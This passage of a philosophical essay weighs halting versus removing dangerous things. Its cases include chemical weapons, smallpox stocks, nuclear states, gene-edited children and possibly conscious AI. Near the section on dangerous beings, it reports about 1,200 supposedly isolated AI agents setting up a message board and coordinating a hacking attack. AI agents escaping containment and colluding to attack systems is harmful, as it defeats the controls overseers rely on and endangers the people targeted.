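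Unlike refrigerators, chemical weapons aren't needed for ordinary life, and a government that keeps a stock can use it at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their weapons, and to destroy their production plants or convert them to peaceful work under inspection. The first deadline was 2007, but the United States didn't destroy the last declared weapons until July 2023, partly because the work was dangerous and people living near the depots objected to plans to burn nerve agents.

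Inspectors can confirm that something was destroyed only if they knew it existed. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. Whoever was responsible still had access to such a weapon after Russia had destroyed its declared stocks.

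A law that stopped production of AI chips, as some people propose, would raise the same question about the chips already in data centres.

### Keeping smallpox in the freezer

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign wiped out the disease, but high-security government laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold frozen samples that would be infectious if thawed correctly.

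A virus copies itself, so the model seems to imply that governments should destroy every sample. Freezing the samples stops the copying and gives governments a third option besides toleration and removal, but it works only while containment holds. In 1978 a medical photographer, Janet Parker, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, where researchers were studying the virus. Nobody has established for certain how the virus reached her.

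In 1996, the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), set a date for destroying the remaining samples of smallpox virus. *Forbes* reports in *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* that later resolutions repeatedly postponed the destruction to allow more research. In 2011, KFF, an American health policy organisation, described two days of heated debate at the Assembly. The two countries that hold the virus led the campaign to keep it, and Iran led the countries that wanted it destroyed. The United States proposed a five-year delay, and the Assembly agreed to three years.

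Fifteen years later the samples are still there. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping them, on the advice of the experts described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The experts want more research to prepare for smallpox and to prevent and treat mpox, a related disease. The Assembly plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if necessary. WHO inspectors visited the American laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but they asked for a plan to deal with other points.

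People who want to keep the smallpox virus argue that unknown samples may exist elsewhere. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a laboratory in Maryland. Hidden samples are a reason to have vaccines and treatments ready, but they justify keeping live virus only if researchers need it for that work, and experts disagree about whether they do. A review that WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Critics add that scientists already know the full genetic sequence and manufacturers can make vaccines without live smallpox.

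Knowing the sequence also limits what destroying the samples could achieve. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. If someone could do the same with smallpox, destroying the samples would remove the risk of an accident or theft at the two laboratories, but not the risk that the disease returns. Scientists would also lose less by destroying them, since they could recreate the virus if they urgently needed it.

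### Five states that kept their bombs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and China had tested its first bomb just over two years before the cut-off. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

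This went further than ordinary grandfathering because the five could also keep building. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. His complaint is hard to dismiss. If nuclear weapons are too dangerous for India, it isn't obvious why they are safe in China, since testing a bomb early doesn't show that a country will be careful with it.

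The arrangement can still be justified to the countries it favours less. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either. Nobody in 1968 could have forced the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm, and waiting until they agreed would have left other countries free to build bombs. An unequal rule may be fair if those who do worse under it still gain from it and no more equal rule is achievable.

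But that defence holds only while equality really is out of reach, and it doesn't excuse the five from working towards it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states have a duty to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, which shows that a state can give up its own weapons. In 2017, 122 states frustrated by the five's slow progress voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

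The inequality also weakens one argument for force. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, while Israel, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, never joined and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. That doesn't mean Iran may build a bomb, but a state that keeps its own weapons can't easily present an attack on another state's programme as enforcement of a rule that binds everyone.

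### What do existing owners deserve?

One argument for grandfathering, or letting owners keep existing devices, is that they relied on the law. An owner may have bought a device when it was legal, and perhaps rebuilt her business around it. A second argument is that owners who can keep their devices are less likely to fight a ban, as the machinists did in Erewhon, or to vote out the government that passed it. Grandfathering may also be the only practical option if officials don't know where the devices are or if owners would hide them.

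These arguments don't all support the same policy. A government can often compensate owners for their reliance, as Australia did, so one that can afford a buyback doesn't need to let them keep the devices. Keeping the peace and avoiding concealment are reasons to let owners keep the devices even if they deserve nothing. But these two reasons apply most strongly to the owners who are most willing to resist, which makes them uncomfortable grounds for an exemption.

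Philosophers have discussed the fairness of grandfathering mostly in connection with climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set most rich countries' targets as percentages of their 1990 emissions, so countries that had polluted more could generally keep polluting more. In 2009 the political philosopher Simon Caney rejected grandfathering as unjust and said he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it.

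Luc Bovens's *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) draws on John Locke's argument that people may take unowned land if they leave enough, and as good, for everyone else. Early emitters used the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty of room in it, and invested in farms, homes and industries that depended on that use. Bovens thinks this history should be given some weight when the world begins to ration emissions.

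Carl Knight's *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) depends less on history. People in countries with high emissions usually lose more when they have to cut their emissions to a given level. Under several theories of justice, such losses matter, so those people should get a somewhat larger share than others in a similar position who have emitted less. Knight thinks the argument works best for dividing emissions among rich countries, and it gives a rich country little claim against a poor one.

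Neither argument would protect all owners of the invented devices. Bovens's argument applies to someone who bought a device before anybody suspected a danger, but not to someone who bought one last month to get it before the ban. Knight's argument supports helping those who would lose most, such as a patient whose treatment depends on a device, but they could often be helped in ways other than letting them keep it.

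A larger difference between the two cases is that governments rationing emissions can first settle on a total that the world can tolerate, and then argue about who gets what share. If parliament lets every owner keep her device, the exemption determines how much danger everyone else has to live with. Even if an owner has an excellent claim to be treated as well as other owners, that doesn't entitle her to impose a risk on the rest of the country.

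The usual objection to grandfathering is that it rewards the people who created the danger. A factory that made devices carelessly for years might sell its remaining stock at a high price, while one that stopped early out of caution would have nothing to sell. American machine-gun owners did nothing to earn the rise in the value of their guns. The objection is weaker against owners who never knew of a danger. A government can meet much of it by banning resale or charging owners a yearly fee that takes back the windfall, though neither measure would make the devices safer.

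The prospect of an exemption can also increase the danger before the ban begins. If parliament announces a year in advance that owners may keep any devices they have when the ban starts, people have a reason to buy before then. Suppose the factories double their output to 200 devices in that year. On the model's figures, the extra 100 add 0.2 expected catastrophes, as much as postponing the halt by another year. Parliament could prevent the rush by exempting only devices already owned on the day it first announced the ban, and refunding anyone who lawfully bought one after that.

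At the original risk of one in a million, letting the 1,000 devices wear out would leave about a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. That is a lot to accept for devices that are only useful, and a buyback could reduce it without injuring anyone. Tolerating the devices would be easier to defend if they kept patients alive, or if most owners would hide them. Even then, parliament could forbid sales, require inspections and set a deadline for owners to give up the last device.

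## What if the existing instances can themselves be wronged?

In Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and immediately abandons him. The creature, lonely and hated by everyone he meets, murders Victor's young brother and lets a servant hang for it. He then asks Victor for a female companion and promises to live with her in South America, far from other people. Victor agrees, but he tears the second creature apart when she is half finished.

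Victor Frankenstein gives several reasons for not making a female creature. She might be even more violent than the first creature, and she might not keep a promise he had made before she existed. The two might hate each other. Worst of all, they might have children, and "a race of devils" could threaten the survival of humanity. These are serious reasons for not making her, but they would be poor reasons for killing her if she were already alive, because none of them concerns anything she has done.

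Even as reasons for not making her, they have a weakness, because Victor could perhaps have dealt with his worst fear by making her unable to have children. Instead he broke his promise, and the creature took revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and his bride. On his deathbed Victor still defends his decision, saying that he had a duty to make the creature happy but a greater duty to other people.

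Victor never really decides to tolerate the first creature. He lets him go on the night he destroys the companion, soon regrets it, and spends his last months hunting him. The creature can't have children alone, so Victor's fear of descendants gives him no reason to kill him. The murders do, because the creature chose to commit them and threatens more, so he may be liable to be killed if nothing milder would stop him. He wasn't liable to any harm on the night Victor abandoned him, because he hadn't hurt anyone.

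### Not making and destroying

If nobody makes a being, it has no life that could go better or worse. Once it exists, it may have pleasures, plans and a wish to go on living. A halt to production therefore has to be justified only to those who already exist, such as the people who would have used the technology. Removal also has to be justified to the being that would be destroyed.

Some utilitarians would reject this asymmetry because, if total happiness is what matters, preventing a happy life can lose as much happiness as painlessly ending one. The philosopher Jan Narveson replied in the 1970s that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. Most people seem to agree with him, since they don't think deciding against having a child is comparable to killing one.

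A halt can still harm beings that already exist. When Victor destroyed the companion, he condemned the creature to be the only one of his kind. The creature had a real complaint, but it was about his own loneliness and not on behalf of the companion.

The asymmetry is also weaker when a new being's life would be miserable, because making it creates a victim who can complain. This is a strong reason not to make it. Once it exists, though, its misery is a reason to help it before anyone considers ending its life.

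### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent parents from infecting their children, and nobody could predict all the effects of the editing. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two of his collaborators. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo.

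The children have the same rights as other children. They may pass the edited genes to their own children, much as Victor feared the creatures would multiply, but that would not entitle anyone to sterilise them. In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, proposed special medical care for the children, with regular checks of their genomes. Other researchers worried that so much monitoring would harm them. Both sides assumed the children had interests to protect.

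This is a kind of grandfathering, but it avoids the usual objection that an exemption rewards those who created the danger, because it protects the children, while the maker went to prison. But the case is easy because the girls threaten nobody. If an edit had given them a deadly infectious disease, the government would have had to weigh their freedom against other people's lives.

### Embryos that had to be destroyed

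Some cloning laws did the opposite and let people make new instances but not keep them. In 2001 Britain allowed licensed scientists to clone human embryos for research but made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb. Scientists also had to stop growing any embryo by 14 days, around the time the first sign of a body plan appears. In the United States, a 2003 Senate bill would have set similar rules. Opponents called this "clone and kill" because it would allow scientists to create human embryos and then forbid anyone to let them live. Congress passed neither that bill nor a rival one that would have banned all human cloning.

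Supporters of these rules could answer that an early embryo has no experiences or interests, so destroying it wrongs nobody. Implanting it could produce a child with serious abnormalities, as cloning often does in animals. If they are right about the embryo, their policy avoids making a being that could be wronged, much as Victor did when he destroyed a body that had never lived.

If the opponents are right that an embryo already has the status of a person, the same policy is indefensible, since it permits scientists to create people and then requires their deaths. A ban on implanting embryos would count as removal because the beings it affects would already exist.

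The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about when a being with moral status begins to exist. A legislature that can't settle this has a reason to stop researchers from making the embryos, since that avoids the risk of killing someone. But patients might then lose treatments that research on cloned embryos could have produced. In 2002 a majority of the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on such research and a permanent ban on cloning to produce children.

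### A moratorium on artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a similar halt for machines, a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries about an "explosion" of suffering, because conscious machines might one day greatly outnumber people.

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might increase it enormously and irrevocably. Nobody can calculate how likely this is, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in something other than an animal. He thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He also wants more research on suffering, which might justify ending the ban early or extending it, but he admits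 that this research could lead to the first machine that suffers.

Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It has conscious experiences.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences suffering as its own.
- Some of its experiences are bad for it, as when its preferences are frustrated.
- It can't experience these states as mere representations. A person in pain, for example, can't distance herself from the pain by reflecting that her brain is producing it.

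Metzinger claims that a system must meet all of these conditions to suffer, but not that meeting them is enough. Engineers might therefore avoid artificial suffering by blocking one condition. For example, a machine might have a model of itself but always experience it as a model, so that it could register a frustrated wish without feeling that the frustration was its own. He cites a warning by Agarwal and Edelman that this would take more computation, which would give companies a reason not to do it.

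The ban would stop people from making new conscious machines, and Metzinger would also protect any that already exist. He thinks people should treat any system capable of a conscious self-model as an object of moral concern, however simple the model is and even if nobody knows whether the system suffers.

But concern about suffering alone can't explain why it would be wrong to erase a conscious machine painlessly. As Metzinger points out, people under anaesthesia don't suffer, and neither would a switched-off machine. If suffering were all that mattered, erasing every conscious machine might be the best policy. To explain why that would be wrong, he needs to add that a being can have an interest in continuing to live.

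Most people have such an interest, or at least a strong desire to survive. Metzinger uses the term "existence bias" for the human tendency to try to stay alive even when it isn't in our interest. Evolution produced this bias, and he thinks rational machines might not have it. If a machine didn't care whether it survived, erasing it wouldn't frustrate any wish, though it might still deprive the machine of good experiences. How much stopping production differs morally from removing existing machines may therefore depend on what kind of mind the makers build.

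### Objections to the moratorium

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument unsound because it rests on a category error. He describes artificial consciousness as a set of capacities that resemble cognition. A machine could be conscious in that sense and feel nothing, so making many such machines wouldn't necessarily cause suffering. But Metzinger is worried about machines that do have experiences, and he accepts that their suffering might be nothing like human suffering. Krzanowski therefore needs to show that machines with experiences are impossible, or so unlikely that the risk isn't worth considering.

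*Review of: "Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology"* (2024), which reviews an earlier version of that paper, objects that Metzinger's argument would also require a massive decrease in the human population. Metzinger can partly answer this by distinguishing not creating from destroying, since he can oppose creating new sufferers without wanting to kill anyone. But the objection still applies to having children, and Metzinger himself thinks humans have far too many negative feelings. He could reply that parents know roughly what a human life is like and often have good reasons to start one, whereas nobody knows what a machine's life would be like.

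The ban would also be hard to define. If nobody knows what makes a system conscious, it's unclear which research risks creating one. A strict reading could stop much of the work on advanced AI, while a lenient one might allow every project whose managers said they didn't expect a conscious machine.

### Sceptics who also want a halt

In recent years the most prominent critic of AI welfare has been Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In an August 2025 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he urged companies to build AI that shows as few signs of consciousness as possible. He called the arrival of AI that merely seems conscious "inevitable and unwelcome". The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that it was unwelcome, but wrote on X that it was a "design choice" (Fortune, 2025).

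Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, criticises Anthropic, which trains its AI model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, so Suleyman points out that Claude's own uncertainty about its status is a predictable result of its training and isn't evidence of anything. He is right to discount it, but discounting it doesn't give us evidence that Claude isn't conscious. He also argues that consciousness very likely requires a living body, though he accepts that the science isn't settled.

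Better tests may not settle it either. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that however much scientists learn to measure about an AI, somebody will still have to judge whether what they measured amounts to consciousness.

Despite his scepticism, Suleyman supports something close to Metzinger's halt. In the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he says that building conscious AI would be reckless, if it is possible. If consciousness started to emerge during training, he would call on everyone to stop developing AI until they could "design out those properties". His position is clear enough for future models, but the model in which consciousness had emerged would already exist, and changing or deleting it might wrong it.

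The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to avoid this problem. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Asked in *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) whether this would be like a lobotomy, Hoel compares it to a prophylactic. Developers would design the next generation of models this way and wouldn't strip consciousness from current ones.

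Hoel relies on the asymmetry between preventing a mind and destroying one. But he also expects companies to retire current models quickly, as they do now. If any of those models are conscious, permanently retiring them is a form of removal, even if the company only wants to free computers for a newer product.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model again. After retiring Claude Opus 3, the company interviewed the model about its preferences. *Is AI conscious?* (2026), a news summary of a BBC report, describes the view of Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who supports AI welfare. He thinks the chance that such models have feelings is low but not zero, and that small precautions have few downsides.

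Larger steps could have serious downsides. Sebo himself warns that companies could use AI rights to gain political and economic power, and Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law, expects companies to blame their AI for harm the companies caused. Hoel and Aguirre think that almost any rights for AI could gradually lead to humans losing power. But they distinguish powers, such as voting and owning property, from protections, such as the right not to be tortured. Animals have some legal protection from cruelty but cannot vote, so protecting a conscious machine from pointless destruction would not necessarily give it power over anyone.

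### Dangerous beings that did not choose what they are

The hardest cases involve a being that has moral status and is also dangerous. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill and infected people who ate her food. In 1907 health officials confined her on an island. They released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking, but she went back to it under a false name, and an outbreak at a maternity hospital followed. In 1915 officials returned her to the island, where she stayed until she died in 1938.

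At first Mallon had no reason to know she was dangerous. Her first confinement needed a lesser-evil justification, since she had done nothing to lose her right to liberty. By 1915 she had been warned and had broken her promise, so she bore some responsibility for the danger, though she still doubted she was a carrier. This made her liable to more restriction, but never to being killed, because isolation was enough.

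Suppose the 1,000 devices in the invented country are conscious and have the moral status of people. A device that might fail because of a flaw in its construction is an innocent threat, like Thomson's falling man. Thomson would allow people to destroy it if it were about to kill them. On Otsuka's and McMahan's accounts, it isn't liable to be destroyed, because it isn't responsible for the flaw, so destroying it would have to be justified as the lesser evil.

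A being that deliberately harms people is different, even if somebody else gave it its character. In the novel's epigraph, Milton's Adam asks God, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay", and the creature could ask Victor the same question. But nobody chooses the nature they start with, so if that were a complete excuse, no human being would be responsible for anything. It matters more whether the being can understand reasons not to harm people and act on them. The creature can, since he plans his murders and later feels remorse. A conscious AI that had been trained to pursue a goal and couldn't recognise such reasons would be closer to McMahan's five-year-old, who is dangerous but has done nothing wrong.

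There are three main ways to protect people from such a being:

| Response | What the being loses | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Freedom, and perhaps company | It may escape or influence people outside |
| Suspension | Time, and everything if nobody ever wakes it | Someone may steal, copy or restart it |
| Destruction | Its whole future | Other copies, and makers who can build another |

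Containment lets the being go on living, but the being may be miserable, and the barriers may fail. Suleyman points to an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents set up a message board and coordinated a hacking attack. He argues that such agents would be even more dangerous if they believed people were violating their rights. This is a good reason for developers to be careful about what they train an AI to believe, but it doesn't show that the AI has no moral status. Developers could study an AI's welfare without encouraging it to claim rights. Suleyman proposes keeping speculation about an AI's inner life out of its training and publishing it separately for review, according to Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'*.

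Suspension means stopping the being without destroying what is needed to restart it. This isn't possible for a human being, but it may be for a machine. Suspension prevents suffering, and people can reverse it if they later find a way to make the being safe. But if they never intend to wake the being, suspension takes as much from it as destruction would.

Suppose each conscious device causes ten expected deaths a year, as in the earlier example, or 200 over its 20-year life. If the country could only destroy a device or leave it running, the case for destroying it as the lesser evil would be strong. But if suspending the device removed 99 percent of the risk, the expected deaths over 20 years would fall to two. Destroying it would then kill one innocent being to prevent two expected deaths, and a lesser-evil justification normally requires a much wider margin. A suspended device might not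 wear out, however. Over a century the remaining risk would add up to ten expected deaths, so the country would need to make storage safer or eventually reconsider destroying the device.

A suspended machine is also easier to copy than a person, so it is less clear what destroying it would take away. If a second copy of the same mind is running safely elsewhere, deleting the first may be more like losing some recent memories than dying. But if each running copy is a separate subject, deleting one ends a life however many others there are. Hoel and Aguirre see the fact that current AI is swarm-like as a reason to doubt that it has the lasting self that personhood requires. If a machine were conscious, the same uncertainty would be another reason to suspend it rather than delete it while people try to find out.

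The makers should bear as much of the cost of these protections as possible, because they chose to create a being that didn't choose to be dangerous. They could pay for secure storage or comfortable confinement before anyone considered destroying it to save money. Victor owed the creature care from the beginning, and if he had cared for him, he might never have needed to decide whether to kill him.

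## How should the options be weighed when the stakes are vast and the odds disputed?

A government that fears a technology has to guess how likely a catastrophe is, whether other countries would agree to stop, and how much an attack would slow the work. People who guess the same may still choose differently, because they disagree about whether a large enough benefit can justify harming someone who isn't liable.

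### An invented state and its rival

In an invented example, a state's rival is developing a technology that has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would kill 10 million people in the two countries. The state could propose an enforced halt, which would cut the risk to 2 percent. The rival has a 50 percent chance of accepting, so the expected risk after proposing a halt is 6 percent, halfway between 2 and 10 percent.

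The state could instead attack the makers first and propose a halt afterwards. Suppose the attack slows the work enough to lower the risk if there is no halt from 10 to 9 percent, but also angers the rival, so the chance of agreement falls to 30 percent. The expected risk is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9, or 6.9 percent, not counting any deaths from the attack itself.

The attack looks better than doing nothing (6.9 versus 10), but about two-thirds of that improvement comes from the halt that might follow, and the attack makes the halt less likely.

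If *p* is the chance of agreement after an attack, the expected risk is 9 − 7*p* percent. That is below 6 percent only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Changing any of these four numbers far enough, while leaving the others alone, would make the attack the less risky choice:

| Input | In the example | The attack leaves less risk if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement after an attack | 30% | above about 43% |
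| Chance of agreement without an attack | 50% | below about 39% |
| Risk after an attack if there is no halt | 9% | below about 7.7% |
| Risk under a halt | 2% | above 6.5% |

If the rival would never agree to a halt, the attack would lower the risk from 10 to 9 percent. Even that may be optimistic, because past attacks have sometimes made governments more determined to build a weapon.

An expected-value reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best total. On the original numbers, she would rank the halt first, the attack second and doing nothing last, unless the attack killed more than about 300,000 people.

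### Why a favourable sum is not enough

Now suppose the attack doesn't affect the rival's willingness to negotiate, so the chance of agreement stays at 50 percent. The expected risk after an attack is then 5.5 percent, half a percentage point lower than with a halt proposal alone. With 10 million lives at stake, that difference averts 50,000 expected deaths. If the attack would kill 200 people, the expected-value reasoner would order it unless she could find a better option. She might be able to raise the chance of agreement from 50 to about 56 percent, perhaps by offering trade, which would reduce the risk just as much without killing anyone.

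Even if nothing better is available, the sum doesn't show that the attack is compatible with the 200 people's rights. If the attack can prevent a catastrophe but never cause one, it prevents one in one case out of 200. In the other 199, the 200 people die for nothing, because the catastrophe either was never going to happen or happens anyway. The sum also gives a cleaner's death the same weight as the death of a designer who is knowingly preparing a massacre.

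A strict defender of rights asks whether each of the 200 is liable. She holds an absolutist form of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* associates this position with Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". She would rank the halt first and rather do nothing than deliberately kill an innocent person. But she could allow the state to kill makers who were liable, if nothing milder would work.

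Critics find it paradoxical to forbid a wrong that would prevent many similar wrongs. If murder is so terrible, they ask, why not commit one to prevent five? Many deontologists reply that each person has a duty not to murder, which is different from a duty to minimise the number of murders. That explains the prohibition, but the prohibition is still hard to accept if ten million people will die because the state refused to harm one.

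Absolutists also need a position on risk, because wrecking a factory that seems empty might kill a night watchman. They must either forbid every act that could kill an innocent person, which would include driving, or say how much risk they would permit.

### How many lives are enough?

Threshold deontologists say that rights forbid harming innocent people until the stakes become high enough. Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), takes the legal philosopher Michael Moore as his example. Moore holds that nobody may kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if it would save enough people.

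The two main versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. Suppose none of the 200 people is liable. A simple threshold stays the same however serious the wrong is. If the threshold is 10,000 lives, and expected deaths count, averting 50,000 deaths is enough to permit the attack. A sliding scale requires a larger benefit to justify a worse wrong. If killing each innocent person requires saving 1,000 others, killing 200 requires saving 200,000, so the attack is forbidden.

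Alexander's main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, why not 900 or 2,000? He also objects that a rescuer could make killing an innocent person permissible by putting someone else in danger. If the killing would save 999 people, one short of the threshold, the rescuer could pull one more person into danger to reach it.

A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone the rescuer had endangered on purpose. But if the extra person wandered in by accident, one life would still decide whether the killing was permissible. She could also reply that many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. Nobody can name the exact day a child becomes mature enough to make medical decisions, but five-year-olds clearly aren't. Likewise, it may be clear that three lives are too few to justify the killing and that ten million are enough.

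Vagueness doesn't explain why there should be a threshold at all. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes Alexander's worry that thresholds were added in desperation to escape counterexamples and have no connection with the theory's other ideas. The sliding scale has a further problem. It may give the same answers as a theory that simply adds up lives but counts each person one kills as 1,000. Such a theory would be a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Deontologists could then no longer say that they reject this kind of calculation, only that they use different weights.

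### Walzer's supreme emergency

Michael Walzer sets the threshold for deliberately killing innocent people at the survival of a political community. He thinks leaders may do so in a supreme emergency, when the danger is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and nothing else is likely to avert it. He was stricter in a later essay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes him as requiring the danger of "communal death".

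Walzer's main example is Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. France had fallen, a Nazi victory seemed close, and bombers were Britain's only way of attacking Germany. The bombers were so inaccurate that only a third of those that reached their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of where they aimed. Walzer hesitantly concludes that Britain could justifiably bomb cities while defeat threatened. But by the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and he thinks the emergency was over. Most of the roughly 300,000 Germans killed by the bombing died after that.

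Leaders can also declare an emergency too soon. Winston Churchill was already using the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Walzer thinks the plan was merely expedient, because the Allies had not yet fought a battle and weren't close to defeat.

On Walzer's account, the victims keep their rights, and the leaders who override those rights are guilty of a serious wrong even though they had to commit it. Bellamy, in *Supreme Emergencies and the Protection of Non-Combatants in War* (2004), objects that allowing this contradicts Walzer's rights-based theory, which rejects utilitarianism. Lund, in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011), replies that the exception is tightly limited and fits the value Walzer places on political communities. Lund's reply is more convincing as an account of what Walzer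 believes than as a reason to give communities so much weight.

*Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) gives a case that makes this weight look excessive. Suppose a small community could save itself only by an act that would kill far more people than it contains, with the deaths spread across many communities. Walzer's doctrine seems to permit the act because no other community would disappear.

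Sandin also asks whether a supreme emergency needs an enemy. He imagines farmers who live closely with pigs and ducks and don't know that a deadly flu virus is emerging among them. The only way to prevent a pandemic is to force dangerous drugs on the farmers. The specialists in the invented country with 1,000 devices don't mean to hurt anyone either, though they have heard the warnings. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine could cover such cases but doubts that the doctrine is defensible.

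The philosopher Brian Orend sees a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is wrong, but he still gives rules for choosing. One is that an emergency measure must have a reasonable chance of success. Orend presents this as a rule of survival, but Sandin points out that people facing destruction would sensibly try anything, however unlikely to work. Sandin thinks the rule makes more sense as a moral one, because it is unacceptable to expose innocent people to great risks to reduce one's own risk very slightly.

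The state in the worked example can't claim Walzer's supreme emergency exception, because it has a 50 percent chance of getting an agreement. The exception would rarely cover attacks on makers anyway, since such attacks are most useful long before a danger is imminent.

### Tiny chances and precaution

The problem with expected-value reasoning is that it lets anyone who can describe a large enough disaster justify almost anything. The world has about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. An expected-value reasoner would therefore kill up to 7,999 innocent people to remove that chance. If she also counted 100 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, even a one-in-a-billion chance would outweigh 100,000 certain deaths.

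She could reply that the attack might also cause a disaster, perhaps by starting a nuclear war. At odds of one in a billion, nobody can tell which danger is greater. Experts can be badly wrong even about physics they have studied closely. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but the cut-off would be as arbitrary as Alexander says moral thresholds are. It would also let people ignore a large risk by dividing it into small ones. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the owner of each of the 1,000 hypothetical devices could ignore its one-in-a-million yearly risk, though the devices together have a yearly risk of one in a thousand. None of these replies would let the state ignore a well-supported estimate of 10 percent.

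People who follow the precautionary principle would act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions of the principle would require makers to prove that their technology is safe before continuing.

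That supports a halt, but attackers also introduce a danger, so they would have to show that they wouldn't start a war or drive the rival's programme underground. The precautionary reasoner might instead choose the option with the least bad worst case. A catastrophe is possible whatever the state does, and an attack could add a war to it. On either version of the principle, she would probably rank the halt first and the attack last. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including precautions, because every choice carries some risk.

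### Bostrom's urn

Acting against one technology does not settle what to do about the next. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

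Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

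To illustrate a black ball, Nick Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have made the same discovery. For the same reason, killing him would have gained little time.

Bostrom considers four routes to safety:

- **Restricting technology.** He thinks a general stop to invention is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe in itself. It makes more sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make it easier to produce material for bombs.
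- **Changing what people want.** If a single person could destroy a city, halving the number who wanted to would not be enough. He suggests that it might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.
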